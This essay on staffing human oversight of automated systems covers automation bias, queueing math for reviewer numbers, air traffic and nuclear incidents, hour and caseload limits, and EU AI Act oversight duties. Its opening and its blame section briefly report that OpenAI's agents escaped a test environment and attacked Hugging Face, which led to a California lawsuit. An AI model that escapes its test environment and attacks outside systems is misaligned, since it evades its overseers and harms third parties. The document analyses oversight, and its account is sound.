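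Even a well-practiced operator can't check each decision as it happens if the company introduced the computer because it makes better decisions than people or uses more information than they can follow. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. OpenAI's responders had a similar problem in July, when they could see the damage the agents had done but did not yet understand what the agents were trying to achieve.

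Bainbridge based her argument on industrial experience and earlier psychological research. A study of colonoscopy offers more direct evidence about AI, although its design leaves room for other explanations. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

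The researchers compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those performed without it in the three months after. In the second period, the examination date determined whether doctors used AI, so they could not reserve it for difficult patients.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
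| Afterwards, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained when the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. It is consistent with doctors coming to rely on the tool and searching less well without it.

But the study did not randomly assign doctors or centres to receive AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have contributed. Doctors may have searched less carefully because they were busier. The study includes 795 colonoscopies from the first three months and 1,382 from the next three. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the detection rate even if doctors missed no more than before.

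The third row of the table makes it harder to blame lost skill alone. Trials have generally found that these tools help doctors detect more adenomas, yet detection with AI was lower than unaided detection had been a few months earlier. Either the doctors' skill had declined by more than the tool could make up for, or something else had made adenomas rarer or harder to find. A comparison with similar centres that did not introduce AI over the same months would have helped separate these explanations.

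Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may have kept the ability to recognise an adenoma but changed how they searched, perhaps by waiting for the tool's marker. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and probably easier to reverse. A hospital could check for either problem by measuring each doctor's detection rate before it introduces AI, then again in regular sessions with the tool off.

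### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often a mistake to treat a reviewer who lets something through as the cause. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

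One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators took a light in the control room to mean that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Misled about the state of the reactor, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. Many accounts blamed operator error. The operators did make the wrong decision, but the designers had given them a light that didn't show the valve's actual position.

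Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and did not recover. Elish connects their mistakes with the automation that had left pilots fewer chances to practise flying by hand. This extends Bainbridge's argument to blame, since a company can remove the chance to keep a skill and then hold the operator responsible for not having it.

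Some overseers, however, have real control. The safety operator in the Tempe crash, the only person prosecuted over it, could have watched the road but chose to stream a television show. Uber's failings don't remove the operator's responsibility for the crash. If a bad system excused everyone who worked in it, reviewers would have less reason to resist its pressures.

Experiments also suggest that accountability can improve checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors caused by relying on the aid. This supports telling reviewers that someone will ask for their reasons. It gives weaker support for punishing them severely after an accident, which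 the experiment did not test.

Blaming only the system also carries a risk. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can point to the others and nobody has to answer for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called the problem of many hands. But the people who answer for a failure need not be the ones nearest to it. A manager who removes the second person from a test car, or sets up claim reviews that last about a second, has also made a decision, usually with more time to think about it.

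Aviation has tried to draw the line with a principle called just culture. A 2014 European Union regulation defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason recommends asking whether another person with the same training and information would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual will do little to prevent the next accident. Another driver with the same training would probably not have streamed television at the wheel, but another person on call at OpenAI might well have advised on June 27 that a test could continue, depending on what the on-call staff knew and what their instructions said.

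The main legal action so far over the Hugging Face attack targets OpenAI as an organisation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped the test environment, and blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, along with 100 placeholders for parties the state has yet to identify. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. The court has not ruled on the allegations.

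## How many reviewers does a control point need?

Dividing the average workload by what one person can handle usually gives too few reviewers, because work arrives unevenly and people can't be at their desks all the time.

### From workload to waiting time

Workload, a, is the number of items that arrive per hour multiplied by the hours a careful review takes. Utilisation is workload divided by the number of reviewers, c. If 20 items arrive per hour and each takes five minutes, the workload is 20 × 1/12 = 1.67, enough to keep 1.67 people constantly busy. Two reviewers would be 83% utilised, and each would have ten minutes to spare per hour.

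That sounds comfortable, but about three-quarters of the items would have to wait. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century, worked out how to calculate this. In what engineers now call the Erlang C formula, the chance that an item has to wait is

P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a).

With two reviewers and a workload of 1.67, X is 8.33, so the probability that an item has to wait, P, is 8.33 / (1 + 1.67 + 8.33), or 76%. The mean wait is P times the length of a review, divided by the number of reviewers minus the workload (c − a), or about 11 minutes.

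| Items per hour | Reviewers | Utilisation | Items that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 50% | 33% | 1.7 minutes |
| 16 | 2 | 67% | 53% | 4 minutes |
| 20 | 2 | 83% | 76% | 11 minutes |
| 22 | 2 | 92% | 88% | 26 minutes |
| 23 | 2 | 96% | 94% | 56 minutes |
| 24 | 2 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing |
| 20 | 3 | 56% | 30% | 1.1 minutes |
| 24 | 3 | 67% | 44% | 2.2 minutes |

Increasing arrivals by 15%, from 20 items an hour to 23, makes the mean wait five times as long. At 24 an hour, two reviewers could keep up only if they were never idle. They can't recover the time lost when nothing arrives, so the backlog tends to grow, and they can catch up only by reading less. To get back to 83% utilisation, they would have to cut each review from five minutes to four minutes and ten seconds.

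The formula assumes that items arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly five minutes, the mean wait would be roughly half as long. Bunched arrivals, like the burst of pull requests that one account sent to Apache DataFusion, lengthen the wait. The formula is therefore better for comparing staffing levels than for predicting an exact wait.

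Larger teams can safely run at higher utilisation. With 200 items an hour and 20 reviewers, utilisation is still 83%, but the mean wait falls to about 30 seconds because a reviewer is nearly always about to finish. A utilisation target that works in a large call centre will create long queues at a two-person review desk.

### Why staffing for the average fails

Even if the average of 20 items an hour is right, random variation brings more than the 24 that two reviewers can handle in about one hour in six. Many workplaces also have regular peaks. Suppose 30 items an hour arrive for the first four hours of the day and 10 an hour for the next four. Two reviewers are still 83% utilised over the day, but at the end of the busy period 24 items are waiting, and a new one has to wait about an hour. If items count as approved after half an hour without an answer, many will go through unreviewed, even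 though the reviewers had enough time over the whole day to check them all.

A third reviewer would solve most of this, but the three would be busy only 56% of the time, and a manager looking for savings could easily see the rest as waste. That spare time keeps the wait short and protects against mistakes in the estimate. If a careful review takes six minutes instead of five, two reviewers are at 100% utilisation, while with three the mean wait rises only from about one minute to just under three.

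The length of a careful review is the hardest number to estimate. An organisation that takes it from its own records will measure how fast people work now, which may be too fast. Cigna's records, for instance, would have given 1.2 seconds per claim. A better method is to give reviewers a set of items that includes known bad ones, let them work without time pressure, and measure the pace at which they catch most of the bad ones.

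### Covering one desk around the clock

Staffing one seat around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for time off. If a full-time employee is paid for 2,080 hours a year, of which 200 go to leave and public holidays, 40 to sickness and 80 to training, 1,760 hours remain. A year has 8,760 hours, so one seat needs about five people.

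If reviewers also spend a quarter of each shift away from the screen to stay alert, one seat staffed around the clock needs between six and seven people. Three such seats need about 20. An organisation that announces "24-hour human oversight" but employs only three people to provide it will have either long gaps in coverage or very tired reviewers.

Because of this cost, managers are tempted to leave one reviewer alone at night, when little happens. The average workload may justify this, but a single reviewer has no backup. The chance that an item has to wait equals the reviewer's utilisation, the share of time they are busy. If they are busy 20% of the time, one urgent item in five will have to wait. A second reviewer on the same shift cuts that chance to about 2%.

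### Hospital staff who speed up

Erlang's formula also assumes that people work at the same pace however long the queue is. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested this at a large American teaching hospital and found it was wrong.

The first analysis covered 17,000 trips by porters who move patients around the hospital. When the load rose by 20%, the porters finished each trip about 3% faster. After four hours of unusually heavy load, they slowed down. Porters were useful to study because a trip has a fixed end, so they can't save time by leaving part of it out.

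Doctors can shorten a hospital stay by sending the patient home sooner. Among 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, a 10% rise in the number of patients on the unit went with stays about 20% shorter, or more than two days off an average of 13. But patients who arrived after a busy week stayed about 2%, or six hours, longer for each percentage point by which the load had been above normal. Kc and Terwiesch suggest that tired staff take longer to decide and make mistakes that lead to complications.

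About 6.8% of all patients in the study died in hospital. When the load had been 10 percentage points above normal in the week before a patient's admission, the estimated death rate was 2.2 points higher. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 4.1 points. The load during the patient's own stay had no statistically significant effect on deaths in hospital.

Early discharge seemed to do less harm. For each day a patient left earlier than expected, the odds of dying in the next 30 days rose by 14%. But fewer than 1% of discharged patients died in that period, so the increase amounts to less than one extra death per 1,000 patients.

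The study covers one hospital and did not assign patients to busy or quiet weeks at random. Patients admitted after a busy week may have been sicker in ways the records don't show. Most of the staff were treating patients, which is different from reviewing. Still, the results suggest that a manager who watches only speed could misread a busy day, when people cope by working faster, and miss the harm that follows a busy week.

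People can't speed up indefinitely either. *Past the Point of Speeding Up*, a later study of several hospitals, found that patients' stays get shorter as wards fill up, then get longer again past a certain point. It estimated that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved those hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months.

### Überlingen, 2002

Late on July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane collided near the German town of Überlingen, killing all 71 people on board. A control centre in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. The German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) found that the Zurich controller had not noticed in time that the two were getting too close.

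Two controllers were on duty that night, but one had gone to rest. The other was left with two desks (Taipei Times, 2004) and had to divide attention between the two aircraft and a delayed flight approaching a nearby airport. Technicians were working on the equipment. The radar was running in a reduced mode without its usual visual conflict warning, and the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger and tried to call, but couldn't get through.

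The Zurich controller's first instruction, less than a minute before the collision, made things worse. The controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, their onboard collision-avoidance system signaled them to climb, while the cargo plane's system signaled its crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended.

BFU treats the late instruction and the Russian crew's decision to keep descending as the two immediate causes. Managers at the Swiss air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller resting while the other worked when night traffic was light, and this practice contributed to the late instruction. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* also describes one controller on position as normal for a quiet night. Incomplete and partly contradictory rules about the collision-avoidance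 system contributed to the crew's decision, and more controllers would not have fixed those rules.

The controller had few aircraft to handle, so an average would not have shown the problem. A second task needed attention at the wrong moment, while the warnings and phone lines that might have helped were out of service for maintenance. That maintenance was a good reason to keep both controllers at their desks that night, even if one was normally enough.

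### Washington, 2025

At 8:48 p.m. on Wednesday, January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The tower had separate positions for airplanes and helicopters, but one controller was working both. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the positions had been combined since 3:40 that afternoon. Under the tower's rules, they should normally have been separate until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, though the supervisor could decide otherwise.

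| Time before the collision | Aircraft on the controller's frequency | Of which helicopters |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 8 | 3 |
| 13 minutes | 10 | 5 |
| 7 minutes | 8 | 4 |
| 3½ minutes | 10 | 4 |
| 90 seconds | 12 | 5 |

The controller told investigators about starting to feel overwhelmed 10 to 15 minutes before the collision and thinking about asking for someone else to handle the helicopters. Then a helicopter left the area and the work seemed manageable. When traffic rose again, there was little time to ask. Radio transmissions rose from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 in the last three minutes. When a conflict alert sounded about 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew if they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it, but did not give either crew the standard safety alert.

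Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the investigators had concluded there were enough people to staff both tower positions and that a shortage was not the reason for combining them. The tower was authorised to have 28 certified controllers and had 25 available for work. Five were on duty that evening, and three of them, along with a trainee, were on a break.

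The investigators did blame the tower's staffing. They found that combining the positions increased the controller's workload and worsened performance, and that the traffic called for separate controllers. With two controllers, one would have handled seven airplanes and the other five helicopters in the last 90 seconds, and the helicopter crew might have received an earlier and more useful warning. This is only a possibility, because the crew had already said they could see the jet and would keep clear of it.

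Some controllers preferred the combined position when helicopter traffic was light, because it gave them a fuller picture and they didn't have to coordinate with a colleague. An additional reviewer does create some coordination work. That is a reason to combine positions when traffic is light, but they then need to be separated before it gets heavy, and the tower had no reliable way of doing this.

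The decision depended on a supervisor who had worked for more than four hours without a required break. The supervisor told investigators that the tower had been handling one helicopter at a time, although the controller had at least three on frequency at each count in the last 20 minutes. The tower's procedures also gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief. A fixed limit, such as separating the positions whenever more than eight aircraft are on frequency, would not have relied on a tired supervisor's impression or a busy controller's willingness to ask for help.

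Managers also could not easily see how often supervisors combined the positions. In 2023 the tower stopped requiring a log entry for each change, and in 2024 it stopped requiring a record of the reason. On the day of the collision, the positions were separate for only about an hour and 20 minutes. The NTSB has recommended that towers log these changes and the reasons for them, and that there be limits on how long supervisors work without relief.

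Staffing was one of several causes. The first causes listed in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* are the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the air traffic system's heavy reliance on pilots to see and avoid one another. The report also lists the workload of the combined positions as a cause, and the strain that the airport's traffic regularly put on the tower's staff as a contributing factor.

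The other way to lower utilisation is to let fewer items arrive. In 2023, the regional approach centre asked the FAA to cut arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 32 an hour in good weather. A manager at the tower told investigators that district management had called the request "too political". After the collision, the FAA reduced the rate to 30.

Airlines also made the peaks worse by often scheduling flights in the second half of one hour and the first half of the next. Each hour's total could stay within the limit while the 60 minutes spanning those two halves had up to twice the limit. The NTSB recommended setting the limit per half-hour, as LaGuardia Airport in New York does.

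### LaGuardia, 2026

LaGuardia had its own fatal accident on March 22, 2026, when an Air Canada Express jet hit a fire truck while landing, according to the NTSB's *Jazz Aviation, Air Canada Express Flight 8646 Collides with Fire Truck* (2026). Both pilots died. Good Morning America reported from the preliminary findings that two controllers were in the tower, the standard number for that time of night. One was dealing with another plane that had declared an emergency after abandoning two takeoffs, so the other was transmitting on both the ground and runway frequencies.

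Two days after the LaGuardia crash, Michigan Public's *An air traffic controller was juggling extra roles* (2026) reported that the NTSB had raised concerns about staffing procedures. A government source later said that two controllers had left work early that night, according to CBS News' *2 LaGuardia air traffic controllers left work early before deadly collision*. In August the FAA moved to fire two controllers, which started a wider debate about staffing and a practice controllers call the "early shove", according to Larson, Robbins and Rose's *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (2026).

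The preliminary findings do not establish whether more controllers would have prevented the crash, but they show a weakness in the standard staffing for that shift. Two people were enough for two jobs only as long as neither had an emergency, and an airport should expect emergencies. One way to test a staffing plan is to remove one person and see whether the rest could still do the work carefully.

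## Do legal limits on hours and caseload work, and does AI law set any?

An employer who knows how many reviewers a job needs may still hire fewer, because doing so saves money immediately, while missed items may take years to surface. Regulators in a few industries have therefore set numerical limits. American rules cap how many cervical smears one person may screen in a day and how many hours a nuclear reactor operator may work. European rules limit how long an airport screener may look at X-ray images without switching tasks. Laws on AI oversight require training and authority for reviewers but set no comparable numerical limits.

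### A hundred slides a day

A Pap smear is a sample of cells from the cervix. A screener searches a slide of these cells under a microscope for a few abnormal ones among tens of thousands of normal ones. Most slides contain no abnormal cells. If the screener marks a slide that shows early cancer as normal, the patient may not have another test for a year or more.

In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some American laboratories, known as "Pap mills", paid Pap smear screeners by the slide and let them read up to four times as many as experts recommended. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, and the rules under that law limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours. The limit covers all the laboratories where a person works, so a screener can't exceed it by taking a second job. It is reduced proportionally for anyone who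 screens for less than eight hours, so four hours of screening allows 50 slides. The rule therefore sets a minimum average of 4.8 minutes per slide.

Roberson (2012), in comments to a federal advisory committee, quotes the rule's description of 100 slides as "an absolute maximum" that laboratories must not use as a performance target. Many screeners should have a lower limit. A supervisor must set each screener's limit based on measured performance, including a second look at 10% of the cases the screener called negative, and reassess it at least every six months.

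New machines soon made the limit harder to apply. In 2003 the FDA approved a device that selects the areas of a slide a person should look at. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, the agency allowed up to 200 slides a day with this device and later 170 with a competing one. But a screener who sees something suspicious in the selected areas has to examine the whole slide, which takes much longer. In 2010 regulators told laboratories to count a slide as 0.5 if the screener looked only at the selected areas, and as 1.5 if the screener then examined all of it.

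Even the adjusted limit may be too high. Elsheikh and colleagues (2010) found in a small study that screeners using one of these devices became significantly less accurate above 100 slides a day. In 2013 the American Society of Cytopathology recommended an average of fewer than 70 a day. New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a limit of 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours.

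Nobody can say how many more cancers screeners have caught because of the federal cap, since it took effect at the same time as inspections, tests of screeners' skill and the second look at negative slides. Its clearest advantage is that inspectors can enforce it. Laboratories must record how many slides each person examines and for how long, and inspectors have cited a laboratory that had no written procedure for setting personal limits.

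### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a report that operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987). The NRC found that for at least five months, control room staff, including shift supervisors, had at times slept or been otherwise inattentive, mainly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported that at one point only one of four reactor operators was awake and the shift superintendent was dozing.

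Binding limits on working hours came much later. The NRC had recommended limits since 1982, but plants could make exceptions, and some made them routinely. In 2008 the NRC put stricter limits into its fitness-for-duty rules, 10 CFR Part 26. For reactor operators and other key staff, the main ones are:

- at most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48, and 72 in any seven days;
- at least 10 hours off between shifts, or 8 in some changes of rota, and one break of 34 hours in every nine days;
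- a minimum average number of days off, or, as an alternative, an average of no more than 54 hours a week.

A plant can waive the hour limits and breaks only to deal with a threat to safety or security, and a supervisor must first assess whether the person is fit to continue.

These limits might not have kept Peach Bottom's operators awake. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* argues that the operators made a deliberate practice of sleeping on duty, and that management knew and tolerated it. The NRC's findings partly support this. When it proposed a record fine for the company and fined 33 operators individually, it wrote that all levels of plant management knew or should have known about the sleeping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. The sleeping was concentrated on the night shift, which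 suggests that tiredness also played some part. The plant's remedies included a new shift rotation and less comfortable chairs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

In a later case at the same plant, security officers napped on duty, and the NRC issued a formal finding in February 2008. The NRC had limited guards' hours by order in 2003, but the limits did not prevent the napping. A rule on hours can give people time to sleep at home, but it can't make them attentive at work or make managers act when staff are inattentive.

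A separate NRC rule sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, so a plant that shortens its operators' hours has to hire more people or rearrange its schedule rather than run the control room with fewer. Hospitals had no such minimum when they shortened doctors' hours.

### Twenty minutes of X-ray images

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin bags by X-ray should normally review images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then take at least 10 minutes away from reviewing them. Many spend those 10 minutes on another job at the checkpoint. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit to vigilance experiments like Mackworth's, relying on an airport security expert's account. The limit was not based on studies of baggage screening.

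Tests on real screeners only partly support a 20-minute limit. In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners work through simulated cabin baggage for an hour. Performance did not decline, whether screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes or no breaks at all, but the breaks did reduce their distress.

The 2023 study took place at a working airport. For four months, 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 others stopped after about 20 minutes. The two groups did equally well, catching 85.5% and 85.7% of planted test images. At low and average workloads, the catch rate held steady through the longer sessions. When images came quickly, screeners sped up as the session went on and caught fewer of the threats.

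Meuter and Lacherez (2016) found a similar pattern at another airport. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share of threats they missed roughly doubled. At slower speeds, their catch rate did not fall.

Buser and colleagues suggest that airports could allow sessions of 30 to 40 minutes if further trials give similar results. Working 40 minutes with 10 off would give an airport 20% more screening time from the same people than working 20 with 10 off. But the volunteers in the longer sessions could stop whenever they felt tired, so those still screening late in a session were mostly people who felt able to continue. Their sessions averaged 35 minutes, and they worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. A screener who must work a fixed 40 minutes beside a noisy queue might do worse.

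A limit that varied with the pace of work would fit these results better than a single number. An airport could allow 40 minutes in a quiet period and 20 in a rush. That would be harder to enforce, and it would require more frequent staff rotations during a rush, when the airport has the fewest people to spare.

### Shorter shifts for doctors

Rested screeners still miss things if images come too fast, and trials of doctors' hours suggest that rested doctors also miss things if their workload is too heavy. The trials involved residents, who are doctors training in a speciality, and interns, who are in their first year of training. American hospitals have traditionally had them work shifts of 24 hours or more.

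| Trial | Where | Staffing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Two intensive care units in one hospital | Four interns on the short-shift rota, three on the long one | Interns made 100 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on short shifts and 136 on long ones |
| FIRST (2014–15) | 117 surgical training programmes | Not measured | Death or serious complications in 9.0% of patients under standard limits and 9.1% under looser ones |
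| iCOMPARE (2015–16) | 63 internal medicine programmes | Left to each programme | Deaths within 30 days changed about as much under looser limits as under standard ones |
| ROSTERS (2013–17) | Six children's intensive care units | 8.8 patients per resident on short shifts, 6.7 on long ones | Residents made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on short shifts and 79 on long ones |

The first of these trials, *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004), randomly assigned interns to a traditional rota with shifts of up to 34 hours or to one that limited shifts to about 16. Doctors followed the interns day and night and noted possible errors, which two other doctors then classified without knowing which rota the intern was on. Interns on the traditional rota made 36% more serious errors and more than five times as many serious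 mistakes in diagnosis. Colleagues caught many of the errors in time. The trial was too small to show whether shorter shifts reduced harm to patients, and the rate of preventable injuries across the units was almost the same on both rotas.

The hospital also increased the number of interns from three to four, so patients had as many hours of interns' time as before. On the traditional rota, the three interns were each scheduled for 77 to 81 hours a week, about 240 hours in total. On the new one, the four interns were each scheduled for 60 to 63 hours, slightly more in total.

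FIRST and iCOMPARE tested whether looser rules do harm. Both kept an 80-hour weekly limit for everyone but let some programmes drop the limits on the length of a single shift. Neither found more deaths under the looser rules. In iCOMPARE, the 30-day death rate in those programmes was 12.5% in the trial year and 12.6% the year before, according to HealthDay (2019). Both trials measured patient outcomes, which depend on many people besides the residents, so they could easily have missed a change in the residents' own errors. They also compared sets of rules, and programmes allowed to use long shifts didn't have to use them.

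ROSTERS returned to the close observation used in the first trial. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues (2020) had each of six units work both rotas for eight months. On shorter shifts, residents slept almost four hours more a week and did better on tests of alertness, but they made more serious errors, which surprised the researchers. After statistical adjustment for differences between units and periods, the rate of serious errors was 53% higher on the shorter shifts.

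More patients per resident could explain this. The units had no extra doctors for the new rota, and the number of patients per resident rose by almost a third. Errors increased at the three units where residents had the most patients to begin with, and decreased at the unit where they had the fewest. When the researchers adjusted for patient numbers in one way, shorter shifts were associated with 46% fewer errors, but when they divided patient numbers into three bands instead, shorter shifts were associated with 32% more. They call the workload findings exploratory. Landrigan is firmer in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts*, where he calls workload "a major component" of the errors.

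Shorter shifts also mean that doctors hand patients over to colleagues more often, and details get lost. But handovers increased at all six units, and only three got worse. Handovers also increased in the 2004 trial, where errors fell.

Larger surveys support the limits. Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Research Briefs* describes national surveys in which residents reported over a third fewer errors and injuries after a 16-hour limit was introduced. But the surveys rely on doctors' own reports, and the earlier ones were done up to 15 years before the later ones, during which much else changed.

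The two trials with direct observation are consistent with each other if both sleep and workload matter. An employer who cuts each reviewer's hours by a quarter needs a third more reviewers to cover the same work. Otherwise the reviewers will be overloaded, which may do more damage than tiredness did.

### Queensland's nurses

Caseload limits address overload directly. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required many wards in 27 public hospitals to have, on average, at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Nurses are partly reviewers, since much of their work is noticing that something is wrong. In the 2004 trial, for example, a nurse caught an intern's order for ten times the right dose of a drug.

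*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions, and length of stay* (McHugh et al., 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others in the state. After two years, patients' odds of dying within 30 days had fallen by 11% in the hospitals with the ratio and had not changed significantly in the others. Where nurses had one fewer patient each, the odds of death fell by about 7%. The researchers estimated that shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice what the extra nurses cost.

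The government chose which hospitals to include, so those hospitals may have differed from the others in ways that affected deaths. Still, the study followed both groups over time, and the improvement was linked to how much staffing changed. This supports a caseload limit more strongly than the evidence on the smear cap does. Hospitals also had to find more nurses to meet the ratio, which a limit on hours alone doesn't require.

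### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed oversight duties of any AI law. They apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess credit or help police and border guards. Ordinary coding agents are not classed as high-risk, so the duties usually don't cover a programmer approving an agent's commands.

Article 14 requires the companies that develop such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a term the article uses.

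Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Breaking these duties can cost an organisation up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets a time per case or a maximum caseload. The "necessary support" that Article 26 requires for reviewers ought to include enough time, but the Act doesn't define the term, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to organise their own resources. Article 14 sets a number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely by their face or other features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

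A numerical limit could still come from the developer's instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures and which users must follow. For example, a developer could write that one person should check no more than 60 cases a day. But developers have little reason to set such a limit, because it would make their product more expensive to use than a competitor's.

The AI Act's reference to automation bias also offers limited protection, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still follow wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on developers, although the bias also depends on the workplace. They ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of awareness of it.

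These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the content of the oversight duties for Annex III did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the EU only gained time by postponing it.

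One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The standards still in preparation are the most likely place for a rule on reviewers' workload, such as a requirement to test how many cases a person can check before the catch rate falls.

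### When does a human's involvement count?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation could try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve", so guidelines that European regulators finalised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

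In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber's deactivation of drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic.

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and the government can make regulations about what counts as such involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, warns in its guidance that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because frequent agreement alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't assessing the output.

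California's privacy regulator adopted a similar test in 2025 for important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and loans. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets this test, the business must tell people about the system beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

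| Law | What the reviewer needs | Time per case or caseload | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support | None | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | Authority, competence, all relevant data | None | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Meaningful involvement | None | In force |
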